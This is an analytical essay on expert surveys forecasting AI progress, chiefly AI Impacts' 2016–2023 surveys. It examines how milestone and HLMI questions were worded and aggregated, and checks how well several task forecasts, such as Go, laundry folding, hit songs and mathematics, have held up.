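# Asking AI experts about concrete milestones instead of general AI

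## What the surveys asked, and why they asked about tasks

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect researchers' estimates of when machines will reach a given level of ability. They go back at least to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Michie asked how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level", and most later surveys asked similar questions. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts also asked about 32 specific tasks, including folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestseller. Each task is a milestone, meaning that it is described precisely enough for people to judge later whether AI can do it. AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 tasks again in 2022 and 2023.

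### Human-level AI under many definitions

Early surveys defined human-level AI in different ways. A survey at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% of participants chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked 35 people at a conference about a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and likely to provoke resistance. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

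Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most people work in. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the machine described would exist by 2050. In Müller and Bostrom's, the median year was 2040. The two groups were judging different machines, so the ten-year gap is hard to interpret.

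The 2016 survey kept Müller and Bostrom's term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defined it more strictly. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Most professions" became "every task", "as well as" became "better", and cost was added as a condition. The definition was changed partly because the team feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The stricter wording removes some of the vagueness, but nobody can confirm that machines do every task until they do the last one, so a forecast of HLMI gives little to check along the way.

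Intermediate milestones were one way around this. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, had already used them in a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The four milestones were passing the Turing test (holding a conversation in which people take the machine for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. The median dates for a 50% chance of the first three were 2040, 2030 and 2045, respectively.

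But these milestones still stood for stages of a general mind, and the respondents disagreed on their order. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary, quotes one expert who expected AI to pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Another thought Nobel-level science was easier than the Turing test, because a machine passing the test must also fake human quirks. It was also unclear which version of the Turing test was meant. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* records that the organisers steered people who asked towards a one-hour version, since chatbots might game the five-minute one.

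In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. This forecast could be checked, though one event a few weeks away is little evidence of how well anyone can predict developments over decades.

### The request for tasks

On 30 March 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked readers of the group's blog for more predictions of this sort. In *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (a "bleg" is a request made on a blog), Grace (2016) asked for tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed humans at everything. Grace wanted the tasks to come from across the subfields of AI and to range from nearly possible to very hard. They should also be close to existing, fairly narrow projects, so that researchers could think about them easily. A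 two-legged robot winning a 5 km race would qualify, but winning an interpretive dance-off would not, because it mixed too many skills. Finally, the tasks should relate to specific hard technical problems, such as learning to recognise an object from a single example, and to large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers.

It is hard for one task to meet all five. The robot race is close to existing work, but winning it would change few people's lives. Replacing all drivers would change many lives, but driving is an entire occupation, and the 2016 survey includes truck driving in its questions about jobs rather than in its 32 milestones. One milestone, learning to sort lists of numbers far longer than any in the training data, isolates a technical problem but would mean nothing to most people outside the field. Choosing very hard tasks also makes it harder to choose familiar ones,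 since no narrow project in 2016 was close to writing a bestselling novel.

Tasks that are easy to judge bring a further risk. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to design such tests, warns that forecasters often replace the question they care about with one that is easier to evaluate. For example, they might ask about the bar exam instead of the practice of law. The substitute then tends to be unexpectedly easy for AI. Much of the 2016 list is open to this objection. Seven of the 32 milestones are about playing games well, including Angry Birds, which few people care about for its own sake.

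The tasks changed between Grace's draft and the questionnaire sent out in May. Transcribing speech in a quiet room became transcribing it in a noisy one, and recognising an object after about ten examples became recognising it after one. "Mathematics journals" became "top mathematics journals", and the machine now had to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. The survey also needed a new Go task, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten a top player in a five-game match, which Grace remarked would have been a good example "until recently". The survey asked instead about beating the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. It told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

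Grace and colleagues also saw near-term milestones as a way to test the forecasters. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so many of the forecasts could soon be checked. The team wrote that this would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". A researcher's record on laundry and poker could then help readers judge how far to trust the same researcher's forecast for HLMI. This assumes that forecasting skill carries over from such tasks to HLMI, which the survey could not test.

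### Who answered, and what they had to judge

The 2016 team invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from the 2015 editions of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June, 352 responded, or about 21%. Each saw four milestones drawn at random, so an expert on speech recognition might have had to predict when a machine could fold laundry. Showing only four kept the survey to about 12 minutes but left few answers per milestone. Only 24 people judged the computer game StarCraft 2, and 27 judged the bestseller. The sample also represents machine learning better than robotics, which matters for the physical tasks.

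*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the two later surveys. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers from the same two conferences took part, 17% of those contacted (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS). In October 2023 the team offered $50 for taking part and widened the pool to six publication venues. That brought in 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted, and about 250 answers per milestone. Researchers from the four added venues held views similar to the rest, so the change of pool should not distort comparisons much.

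The team kept all 32 original milestones, including any that AI might already have met, and in 2023 added seven:

- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tuning an open-source language model, that is, training it further for a purpose
- finding and fixing a security flaw in widely used software
- replicating a published machine learning study
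- carrying out a new machine learning study and writing it up
- building a website that takes payments

All but the first are paid work that people already do, which brings them closer to Grace's aim of large changes in the world.

Respondents had to say when each milestone task would be "feasible", meaning that at least one of the labs with the most resources could get it working in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to. Under this definition, labs' lack of commercial interest in a task such as laundry should not delay its date. The definition also makes the date harder to establish afterwards, because if no lab has tried the task, a judge has to estimate when one could have done it.

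The survey asked about general ability in two ways. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, "not adoption". A separate group was asked about full automation of labor, when people could build machines to do any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". Before answering that question, this group estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

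Each question about dates also came in two forms, and a random half of the respondents saw each. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people said how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would happen within set periods. Grace and Salvatier's team described these periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents saw 10, 20 and 50 for the milestones, and 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI because of a typing error. The two framings yield different forecasts, although they should yield the same ones.

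### From three answers to one date

Either framing produces three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. To turn these into one published date, the researchers drew a curve for every respondent, showing the chance that the event has happened by each future year. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, each defined by a shape and a time scale. For each person, they chose the shape and time scale that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three points.

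They then averaged the heights of all the curves, year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the respondents' probabilities that the event has happened by year t, the aggregate forecast for n people is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This pools the answers from both framings.

Averaging respondents' probability curves can give a different date from averaging their 50% dates. In an invented example, Ana gives a milestone a 10% chance within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 33. Ben gives the same chances for periods ten times as long, at 15, 100 and 330 years. Their 50% dates average 55 years. But at 26 years, Ana's curve is at about 83.5% and Ben's at 16.5%, which average 50%, so the published date would be 26 years. By year 55, the averaged curve would have reached 65%.

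The published date also depends on how spread out each person's answers are. Suppose Ben keeps the same 50% date but is much surer of it, answering 81, 100 and 121 years. Ben's curve now stays near zero for decades, and the average does not reach 50% until roughly year 67. The published date has moved by about 40 years, although neither person's 50% date has changed.

A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a firm belief that something will never happen. In 2023 Grace and colleagues entered "never" answers as 100 million years. They also discarded answers that gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible.

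### The dates from 2016

The table shows some of the results that Grace and Salvatier's team published, with the wait counted from 2016. The team called the milestone dates "medians". AI Impacts explains that each is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median answer, the middle respondent's own 50% year.

| Question | What a machine must do | Answers | Years to a 50% chance |
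|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best humans | 39 | 3 |
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 30 | 5.6 |
| School essay | Write a history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 |
| Top 40 song | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | 38 | 11.4 |
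| Go | Beat the best players after a human amount of practice | 42 | 17.6 |
| Bestseller | Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* list | 27 | 33 |
| Research mathematics | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 31 | 43.4 |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 259 | 45 |
| Full automation of labor | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 97 | 122 |

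The forecast date for research mathematics is less than two years before the one for HLMI, which would suggest that proving theorems is among the last human skills AI will match. But AI Impacts cautions against ranking answers from different parts of the questionnaire, because how each part frames its question seems to affect the dates. AI should also be able to do a narrow task before it can do a similarly named occupation, since a mathematician's job includes more than proving theorems.

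AI Impacts published the milestones separately for other forecasters to use. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* reproduces the full descriptions of all 32, and *2016 ESPAI Narrow AI task forecast timeline* (2017) plots the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each. A third page, *Automation of music production* (2017), covers two milestones, the Top 40 song and a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. There, AI Impacts writes that most machine learning researchers expect machines to create top-quality music by 2036. That slightly overstates the result for the Top 40 song, because the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave it a 27.5% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, or by 2036.

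## How wording and averaging change the dates

Forecasts about specific tasks shift with the wording of the question, as forecasts about general AI do, even though a hit song is easier to picture than a machine that can do everything. The surveys allow some tests of this because random groups of respondents saw different versions of the same question. The published dates also depend on how the analyst averages the answers.

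### Asking for a date or for a probability

Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years among people asked how likely it was within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing), and after 17 years among those asked when it would reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities framing). More than 800 people answered each version, so chance can hardly explain a factor of two. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, shows that the gap is also present in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. Among respondents asked for a date, the median answer put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. Among those asked for a probability, the median answer was only 30% within 20 years, and 50% within 40.

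The Top 40 song shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2016, researchers asked when it would have a 50% chance of happening gave a median of 10 years, while those asked how likely it was within 10 years gave only 27.5%. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports "modest evidence" that people generally give later forecasts in the fixed-years framing, where they are given a number of years and asked for a probability. The survey team also saw the effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, while preparing the survey. Nobody knows which framing gives more reliable answers, so Grace and colleagues averaged over both in 2016.

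It is less clear how consistent the effect is across tasks. PatrickL (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the two framings for ten tasks and found that forecasts under fixed years were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five, transcribing speech, looks misplaced. AI Impacts' published table gives it a median chance of 65% within ten years under fixed years, against 50% under fixed probabilities, so the fixed-years forecast is earlier. In the same table, 15 tasks have a median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance. Under fixed years, the forecasts are later for seven of these, the same for five and earlier for three. Each median comes from only about 20 people, so some of the variation is probably noise.

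The 50% dates understate the difference, though. For six tasks, including telephone banking, laundry and StarCraft 2, researchers asked for dates gave a median of exactly ten years for a 90% chance. Researchers asked for probabilities gave the same tasks median chances of between 40% and 70% within ten years. The two groups agree on the 50% date for some tasks, including beating professional testers at all Atari games, which both gave an even chance at ten years. But for that task, the group asked for dates reached 90% at 15 years, while the group asked for probabilities was only at 60% at 20 years. People who state probabilities seem to approach certainty more slowly, even when both groups agree on the 50% date.

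### Every task or every occupation

The two general questions differ by much more than the two framings do. Grace and colleagues give these years for the three surveys:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 10% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

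Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. But respondents put full automation between 69 and 104 years later than HLMI. In 2016, the median chance they gave within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. The questions also differ in what comes before them. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and only the people asked about full automation had first estimated when particular jobs would be automated. In 2023, when asked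 for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare.

This last difference may mean that thinking about particular jobs pushes a general forecast back by decades, and the 2016 answers are consistent with that. Under fixed probabilities, the median forecast for a 50% chance of automation was 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons, 50 for AI researchers and 100 for an occupation that respondents themselves had picked as likely to be automated late. For full automation it was 90 years, close to the 100 they had just given for that last occupation. People who answered the HLMI question without such a list gave a median of 40 years, sooner than the forecast for AI researchers alone. AI Impacts concluded that asking about specific jobs "massively changes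 HLMI forecasts".

The surveys cannot confirm this, because the wording and the preceding questions always changed together. Only the respondents who dated full automation were asked to think about jobs first. A different concrete exercise led to an earlier date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their research area and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues projected each area forward at a constant rate and got a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. So thinking about something specific does not always make researchers more cautious, and it may matter whether they think about their own field or about a surgeon's job.

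Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either general question. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation.

### Tasks and general forecasts that do not fit together

If researchers built their general forecasts from forecasts for particular tasks, the two should move together. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the 50% date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both years moved an average of 1.0 year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

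Part of the contrast comes from the length of the waits. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move. But the shift for HLMI was also larger in proportion to the wait. Thirteen years is about a third of the 38-year wait for HLMI in 2022, while one year is a tenth of a ten-year wait. Some of the hardest tasks also barely moved. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers in the fixed-probabilities framing using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. HLMI came 12.5 years closer and a bestselling novel 6 years closer, but the date for routinely proving publishable theorems changed by less than a tenth of a year. The margin of error for the theorems is about seven years either way, so the true shift could be moderate but is unlikely to be as large as the one for HLMI.

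From 2016 to 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared moved later. Some of these forecasts had to move later. In 2016, the forecast for AI beating the best Angry Birds players was 2019, so anyone who thought in 2023 that AI still could not do this had to name a later year. This cannot explain why the HLMI forecast moved earlier.

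The forecasts also conflict within a single survey. The 2023 paper's chart of all the milestones places solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics just after HLMI, which is dated 2047, though the paper gives no exact year for the mathematics problem. Human mathematicians sometimes solve such problems, so machines that are better than people at every task should be able to solve them too (AI has since done so), and the mathematics milestone should come before HLMI. About 250 people judged each task and 1,714 judged HLMI, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The published dates are still inconsistent, and a reader cannot treat the tasks as steps on the way to HLMI.

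### One set of answers, several dates

Even with the wording fixed, "the 2016 prediction" for a task can mean different years, depending on whether it refers to the median answer or the aggregate forecast. For Go after a human amount of practice, the median answer was 8.5 years, or about 2024.5, while the aggregate forecast in the 2016 paper was 17.6 years, or about 2034. For the school essay, the median answer gives 2023 and the aggregate forecast gives 2026.

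These dates differ for two reasons. First, the median answer comes only from people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, while the aggregate forecast pools both groups. The groups were far apart on Go. The median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50, which implies an even chance only after about 40 years. Second, the aggregate forecast averages whole curves, which can move its date far from the median respondent's.

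*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers alongside a new survey and got another set of dates by averaging differently. It fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, as before, but then took the median of the curves' shapes and the median of their time scales, and drew a single curve from those two numbers. It cites evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to extreme answers. The table compares the resulting 50% dates, all from the 2016 survey.

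| Question | Median answer, fixed probabilities | Aggregate forecast, 2016 paper | Reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2020 | mid-2021 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | late 2033 |
| Bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2059 |
| HLMI | 2056 | 2061 | 2058 |

The Atari date moves by about nine years depending on the method, although the median respondents in both framings gave an even chance at ten years. Taking the medians of shape and time scale separately can combine values from different people, so the final curve may not resemble anyone's forecast. The date for HLMI, the vaguest question in the table, varies by only five years. On this evidence, describing a task precisely does not stop its date from depending on the choice of method.

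Adamczewski tested several of these choices on the 2023 data and found that the type of curve made little difference to the overall result. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points, and some fits are poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most fits were acceptable, which may be why replacing the gamma curves with curves that match every point barely changed the average.

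The method of averaging mattered much more. The mean of the years that people named is useless because the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median wait is 70. The practical choice is between the mean and the median of people's probabilities for each year. For full automation by 2040 or 2060, most respondents' curves are close to zero but a minority's are high, which lifts the mean well above the median. By 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average can be a probability that few respondents would give.

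Adamczewski prefers the median and also pools the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI forecast reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 should not be treated as the corrected date. One objection to pooling is that it combines two groups who disagree by decades and produces a date that neither gave. Adamczewski replies that earlier papers already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also conflict, and that most readers will remember only one number. That is a fair point about consistency, but it does not make the pooled date more meaningful.

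Better advice from the same analysis is to report a range, such as 2048 to 2103, and to show how far respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys. It ran another survey in 2024 but had not yet released the results when its *FAQ* appeared in October 2025.

### The same people three years later

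Dates may shift between surveys because different people answered. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts across the two surveys. This group saw the original definition of HLMI, and each person saw the same framing as before. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

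The team also surveyed a new group of researchers and used 296 of their responses. The general question set an easier target this time, because machines had to outperform the median paid human at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The new group's date was still later, at 2060 compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents under the same averaging method, although an easier target should bring the date forward. The framing effect appeared again, as respondents given fixed probabilities predicted shorter waits. The paper reports a difference of 57%, but this treats a coefficient of −0.57 for the logarithm of the wait as a percentage, when it corresponds to a difference of about 43%.

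The general forecast did not change, but many task forecasts changed a lot. Of 18 milestones shared with the 2016 survey, 13 had earlier dates in the new group. The date for the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. The opposite happened between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI forecast changed a lot and the task forecasts very little. Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between people's task forecasts and their general ones. This is a weak test, since each person judged only three tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that people base one kind of forecast on the other.

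Comparing the task dates is difficult because the 2019 survey replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which is much easier to check afterwards. A lab cannot achieve something that is not yet feasible, so this change should make dates later, if it has any effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an earlier date in 2019 must therefore reflect a real change in beliefs, but this is too strong, since the respondents were different people and some of the differences are significant on one statistical test and not on another. Later dates are even harder to interpret. The forecast for Angry Birds moved from mid-2020 to late 2022, and researchers may have become more pessimistic about the game, or they may have doubted that any lab would choose to finish the work and announce it.

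## Six milestones and what became of them

The surveys asked when a leading lab could make AI do a task, but the public record mostly shows what labs have chosen to do. This difference hardly matters for tasks AI has visibly done, but it leaves the outcome open for tasks nobody has seriously attempted. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and marked all eight of the original tasks in the table as not yet done. Whether most of them count as met depends on a few words in their descriptions.

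| Task | Published date, 2016 survey | Median answer, 2022 survey | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2034 | 2032 | "only on as many games" |
| StarCraft 2 | 2022 | 2025 | "given a video of the screen" |
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | "new levels" |
| Laundry | 2022 | 2027 | "as well and as fast" |
| Top 40 song | 2027 | 2029 | "good enough" |
| Bestseller | 2049 | 2032 | "good enough" |
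| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2027 | "the best human entrants" |
| Publishable theorems | 2059 | 2037 | "routinely and autonomously" |

The 2016 dates are aggregate forecasts and the 2022 dates, which Alexander lists, are median answers, so small differences between the columns mean little.

### Go with a human amount of practice

The survey's Go milestone tests how efficiently a program learns, which AlphaGo's victory in 2016 did not. The estimate that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which also describes AlphaGo's training. AlphaGo first trained on 160,000 games between human experts, more than three times Lee's total, and then played 30 million against itself (the survey quoted a hundred million).

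Later programs learned from fewer games, but still from millions. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. It overtook a strong earlier program, ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the gain came from extracting more information from each game. A win or loss alone gives a program little information about where it went wrong, so KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. This let it trace a defeat to a particular area. Its main training run still took 4.2 million games, 84 times Lee's total.

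In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to copy how people review their mistakes. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, begins every practice game from an empty board. Their version often restarts from positions it has badly misjudged, which it finds by comparing its evaluations with how the games turned out. Across small-board Go and two other board games, it gained an average of 77 Elo rating points over AlphaZero, equivalent to winning about 61% of games against it. That is a useful gain, but nowhere near an 84-fold reduction in practice games. The Go experiments also used a 9×9 board, which has 81 points instead of the usual 361. Tsai and colleagues still say AlphaZero needs millions of games.

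On this evidence the milestone is unmet, though its published date is still eight years away. Its wording is also ambiguous. A program could train on 50,000 games annotated by KataGo and so benefit indirectly from the millions of games KataGo learned from, which would meet the limit but defeat its purpose. The wording also doesn't make clear whether a game restarted halfway through counts as a whole one. Human players learn from teachers, books and reviews as well as from games, and a count of games leaves out that help.

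### StarCraft 2 from a video of the screen

In the 2016 paper by Grace and colleagues, the description of this task breaks off after "at least 50", omitting its most important condition. The full version, which they published with the later surveys, requires AI to beat the best human players at least 50% of the time, "given a video of the screen".

DeepMind's program AlphaStar came close to the first half of this. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won all five games of a match against MaNa, a leading professional. Later that year, a version with limits on how fast it could act ranked above 99.8% of human players, but still below the very best. It also won games against the champion Serral, though not under normal playing conditions.

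People who have scored the list disagree about whether AlphaStar's results are enough. The answer depends on whether "the best human players" means professionals in general, some of whom AlphaStar beat convincingly, or the few strongest players in the world, whom it fell short of. The second reading fits the words better, since a player who beats 99.8% of a large population can still lose regularly to its champions.

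The video condition is harder to dismiss. AlphaStar received data about the units on the map directly from the game, so it never had to recognise them in an image. One argument for counting the milestone anyway is that a lab could have trained a separate vision system to turn the picture into the same data. A lab could also have removed the speed limits, since the survey didn't require them. DeepMind imposed them because winning by clicking faster than any human would be little evidence of strategic skill.

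These are good reasons to think the task was feasible by about 2022, the published date, but there is also some evidence against it. After losing five games, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move its view around the map, as people do. Restricting what the program could see made it weaker, at least in a version with little training. AlphaStar therefore did not complete the task as written, though the task was probably within reach of a lab willing to work on it for another year.

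### Angry Birds

Researchers in 2016 expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first out of the 32. The median respondent gave it a 90% chance of doing so within six years. The 2022 respondents again named Angry Birds as the task AI would manage soonest, but AI still had not beaten the best human players when Alexander graded the list in 2023.

In theory, the game suits machine learning because a player chooses the angle and force of a catapult shot, the picture is simple, and the score gives immediate feedback. The milestone is difficult because it specifies "new levels". A program can learn which shots work on one level by practising it thousands of times, but on an unfamiliar level it has to predict how a tower of blocks will collapse. It has only a few birds, so one bad prediction can lose the level.

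The survey description refers to AIBIRDS, an annual competition in which programs play levels they have not seen before. Most entrants have been small academic teams. Their failure to beat people shows how hard the game is for a few researchers with modest resources. The survey asked about one of the best-resourced labs in the world, and no such lab is known to have made a serious attempt. This absence of well-funded projects is not evidence that the task was infeasible, though a failed one would be.

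The forecast may therefore have been better than it looks. There is no record of anyone doing it by 2023, which counts against anyone who expected a public result by 2019. Whether a leading lab could have done it by then is a matter of judgement. The respondents may have been right about the difficulty and wrong only if they assumed that somebody would try.

### Folding laundry

Folding laundry has more commercial value than playing Angry Birds, and companies have worked on it. The milestone requires a robot to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Alexander's table shortens this to folding as well as "the best humans", which raises the standard for quality and omits speed.

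Speed is the easiest thing to hide in a demonstration video. A company can show its best attempt, speed up the footage or cut out the failures. A useful test would measure how many items a robot folds per hour, how often it fails and how often a person has to step in. In April 2025, Dyna Robotics published such figures for a robot that folded napkins for 24 hours without help. The robot succeeded 99.4% of the time, at about 60% of human speed.

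That reliability would probably satisfy a shop manager, but the speed is well below what the milestone requires. Napkins are also much easier to fold than laundry, because they are flat and all the same shape. A shop employee handles shirts, trousers and jumpers, some of them inside out. A robot that works at 60% of human speed can still fold more in a day than an employee on an eight-hour shift, because it can run around the clock, so it could be worth buying before it meets the milestone.

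The survey also didn't specify how many garments the employee folds per hour or what counts as a good fold, so a judge would first have to time real shop workers on a fixed pile of clothes. Without that comparison, two judges watching the same robot could reach different verdicts. The milestone is unmet on the 2025 figures. To meet it, a robot would have to fold faster and handle a wider variety of clothing.

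### A bestseller and a hit song

In the 2016 survey, experts expected AI to take 33 years to write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. The expected wait fell to about 16 years in the 2022 survey (about 2038, according to the news site The Decoder) and about 7 years in the 2023 survey (about 2030, according to AI Impacts). Language models improved greatly over that period, and ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys.

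The wording requires a novel or short story "good enough to make it" onto the list. Alexander's version requires a novel that "becomes" a bestseller, which is easier to check but a different task. Sales depend on much besides the writing, so a book can be good enough for the list without reaching it. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a crime novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. It sold only about 1,500 copies in hardback before a newspaper revealed who had written it, and then the same text went to the top of the bestseller lists.

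The same problem applies to AI novels. An excellent one might go unnoticed because no publisher would promote it, while a mediocre one might sell because people were curious. An author who used AI to write most of a bestseller might also never admit it. After winning the Akutagawa Prize, a major literary award, in January 2024, the Japanese novelist Rie Qudan did say that about 5% of the winning novel came from ChatGPT. Because a human wrote most of that book, it is weak evidence about what AI can write alone.

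The evidence is better for songs. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song released under the name Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's US chart of country song downloads. The same month, Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, appeared on a Billboard radio chart. Neither chart is the US Top 40, which counts downloads, streaming and radio play across all genres. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to lead a download chart in one genre.

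Xania Monet's case also raises the question of who composed the song. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses AI to produce the music and the voice. The milestone requires the system to "output the complete song as an audio file" but doesn't specify whether a person may supply the lyrics. A strict judge would want the system to write the lyrics too.

Taken literally, "good enough" is a fairly low standard, because a song or book only has to match the weakest one that ever makes the chart. The 2025 songs suggest that AI music had already come close to meeting it, ahead of the published date of 2027. For books, sales are a poor guide, whether high or low. Judges would learn more by giving readers a mix of whole AI-written novels and real bestsellers without saying which ones AI had written.

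### Mathematics

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. The published date for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition was 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. The model used a lot of computing time and did not take the exam under the same conditions as the students, but the survey set no time limit. The milestone as worded has therefore been met, about 25 years early.

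The 2023 survey added a much harder task, in which AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives a wait of 27 years, until 2050. In November 2026, AI was instrumental in proving the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the pattern of the prime numbers.

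The word "more" means that people may choose the problem and give it to the system. Checking the finished proof should not count as input either, but suggesting an approach or repairing a gap would. The Riemann proof therefore meets the condition only if the system worked without such help.

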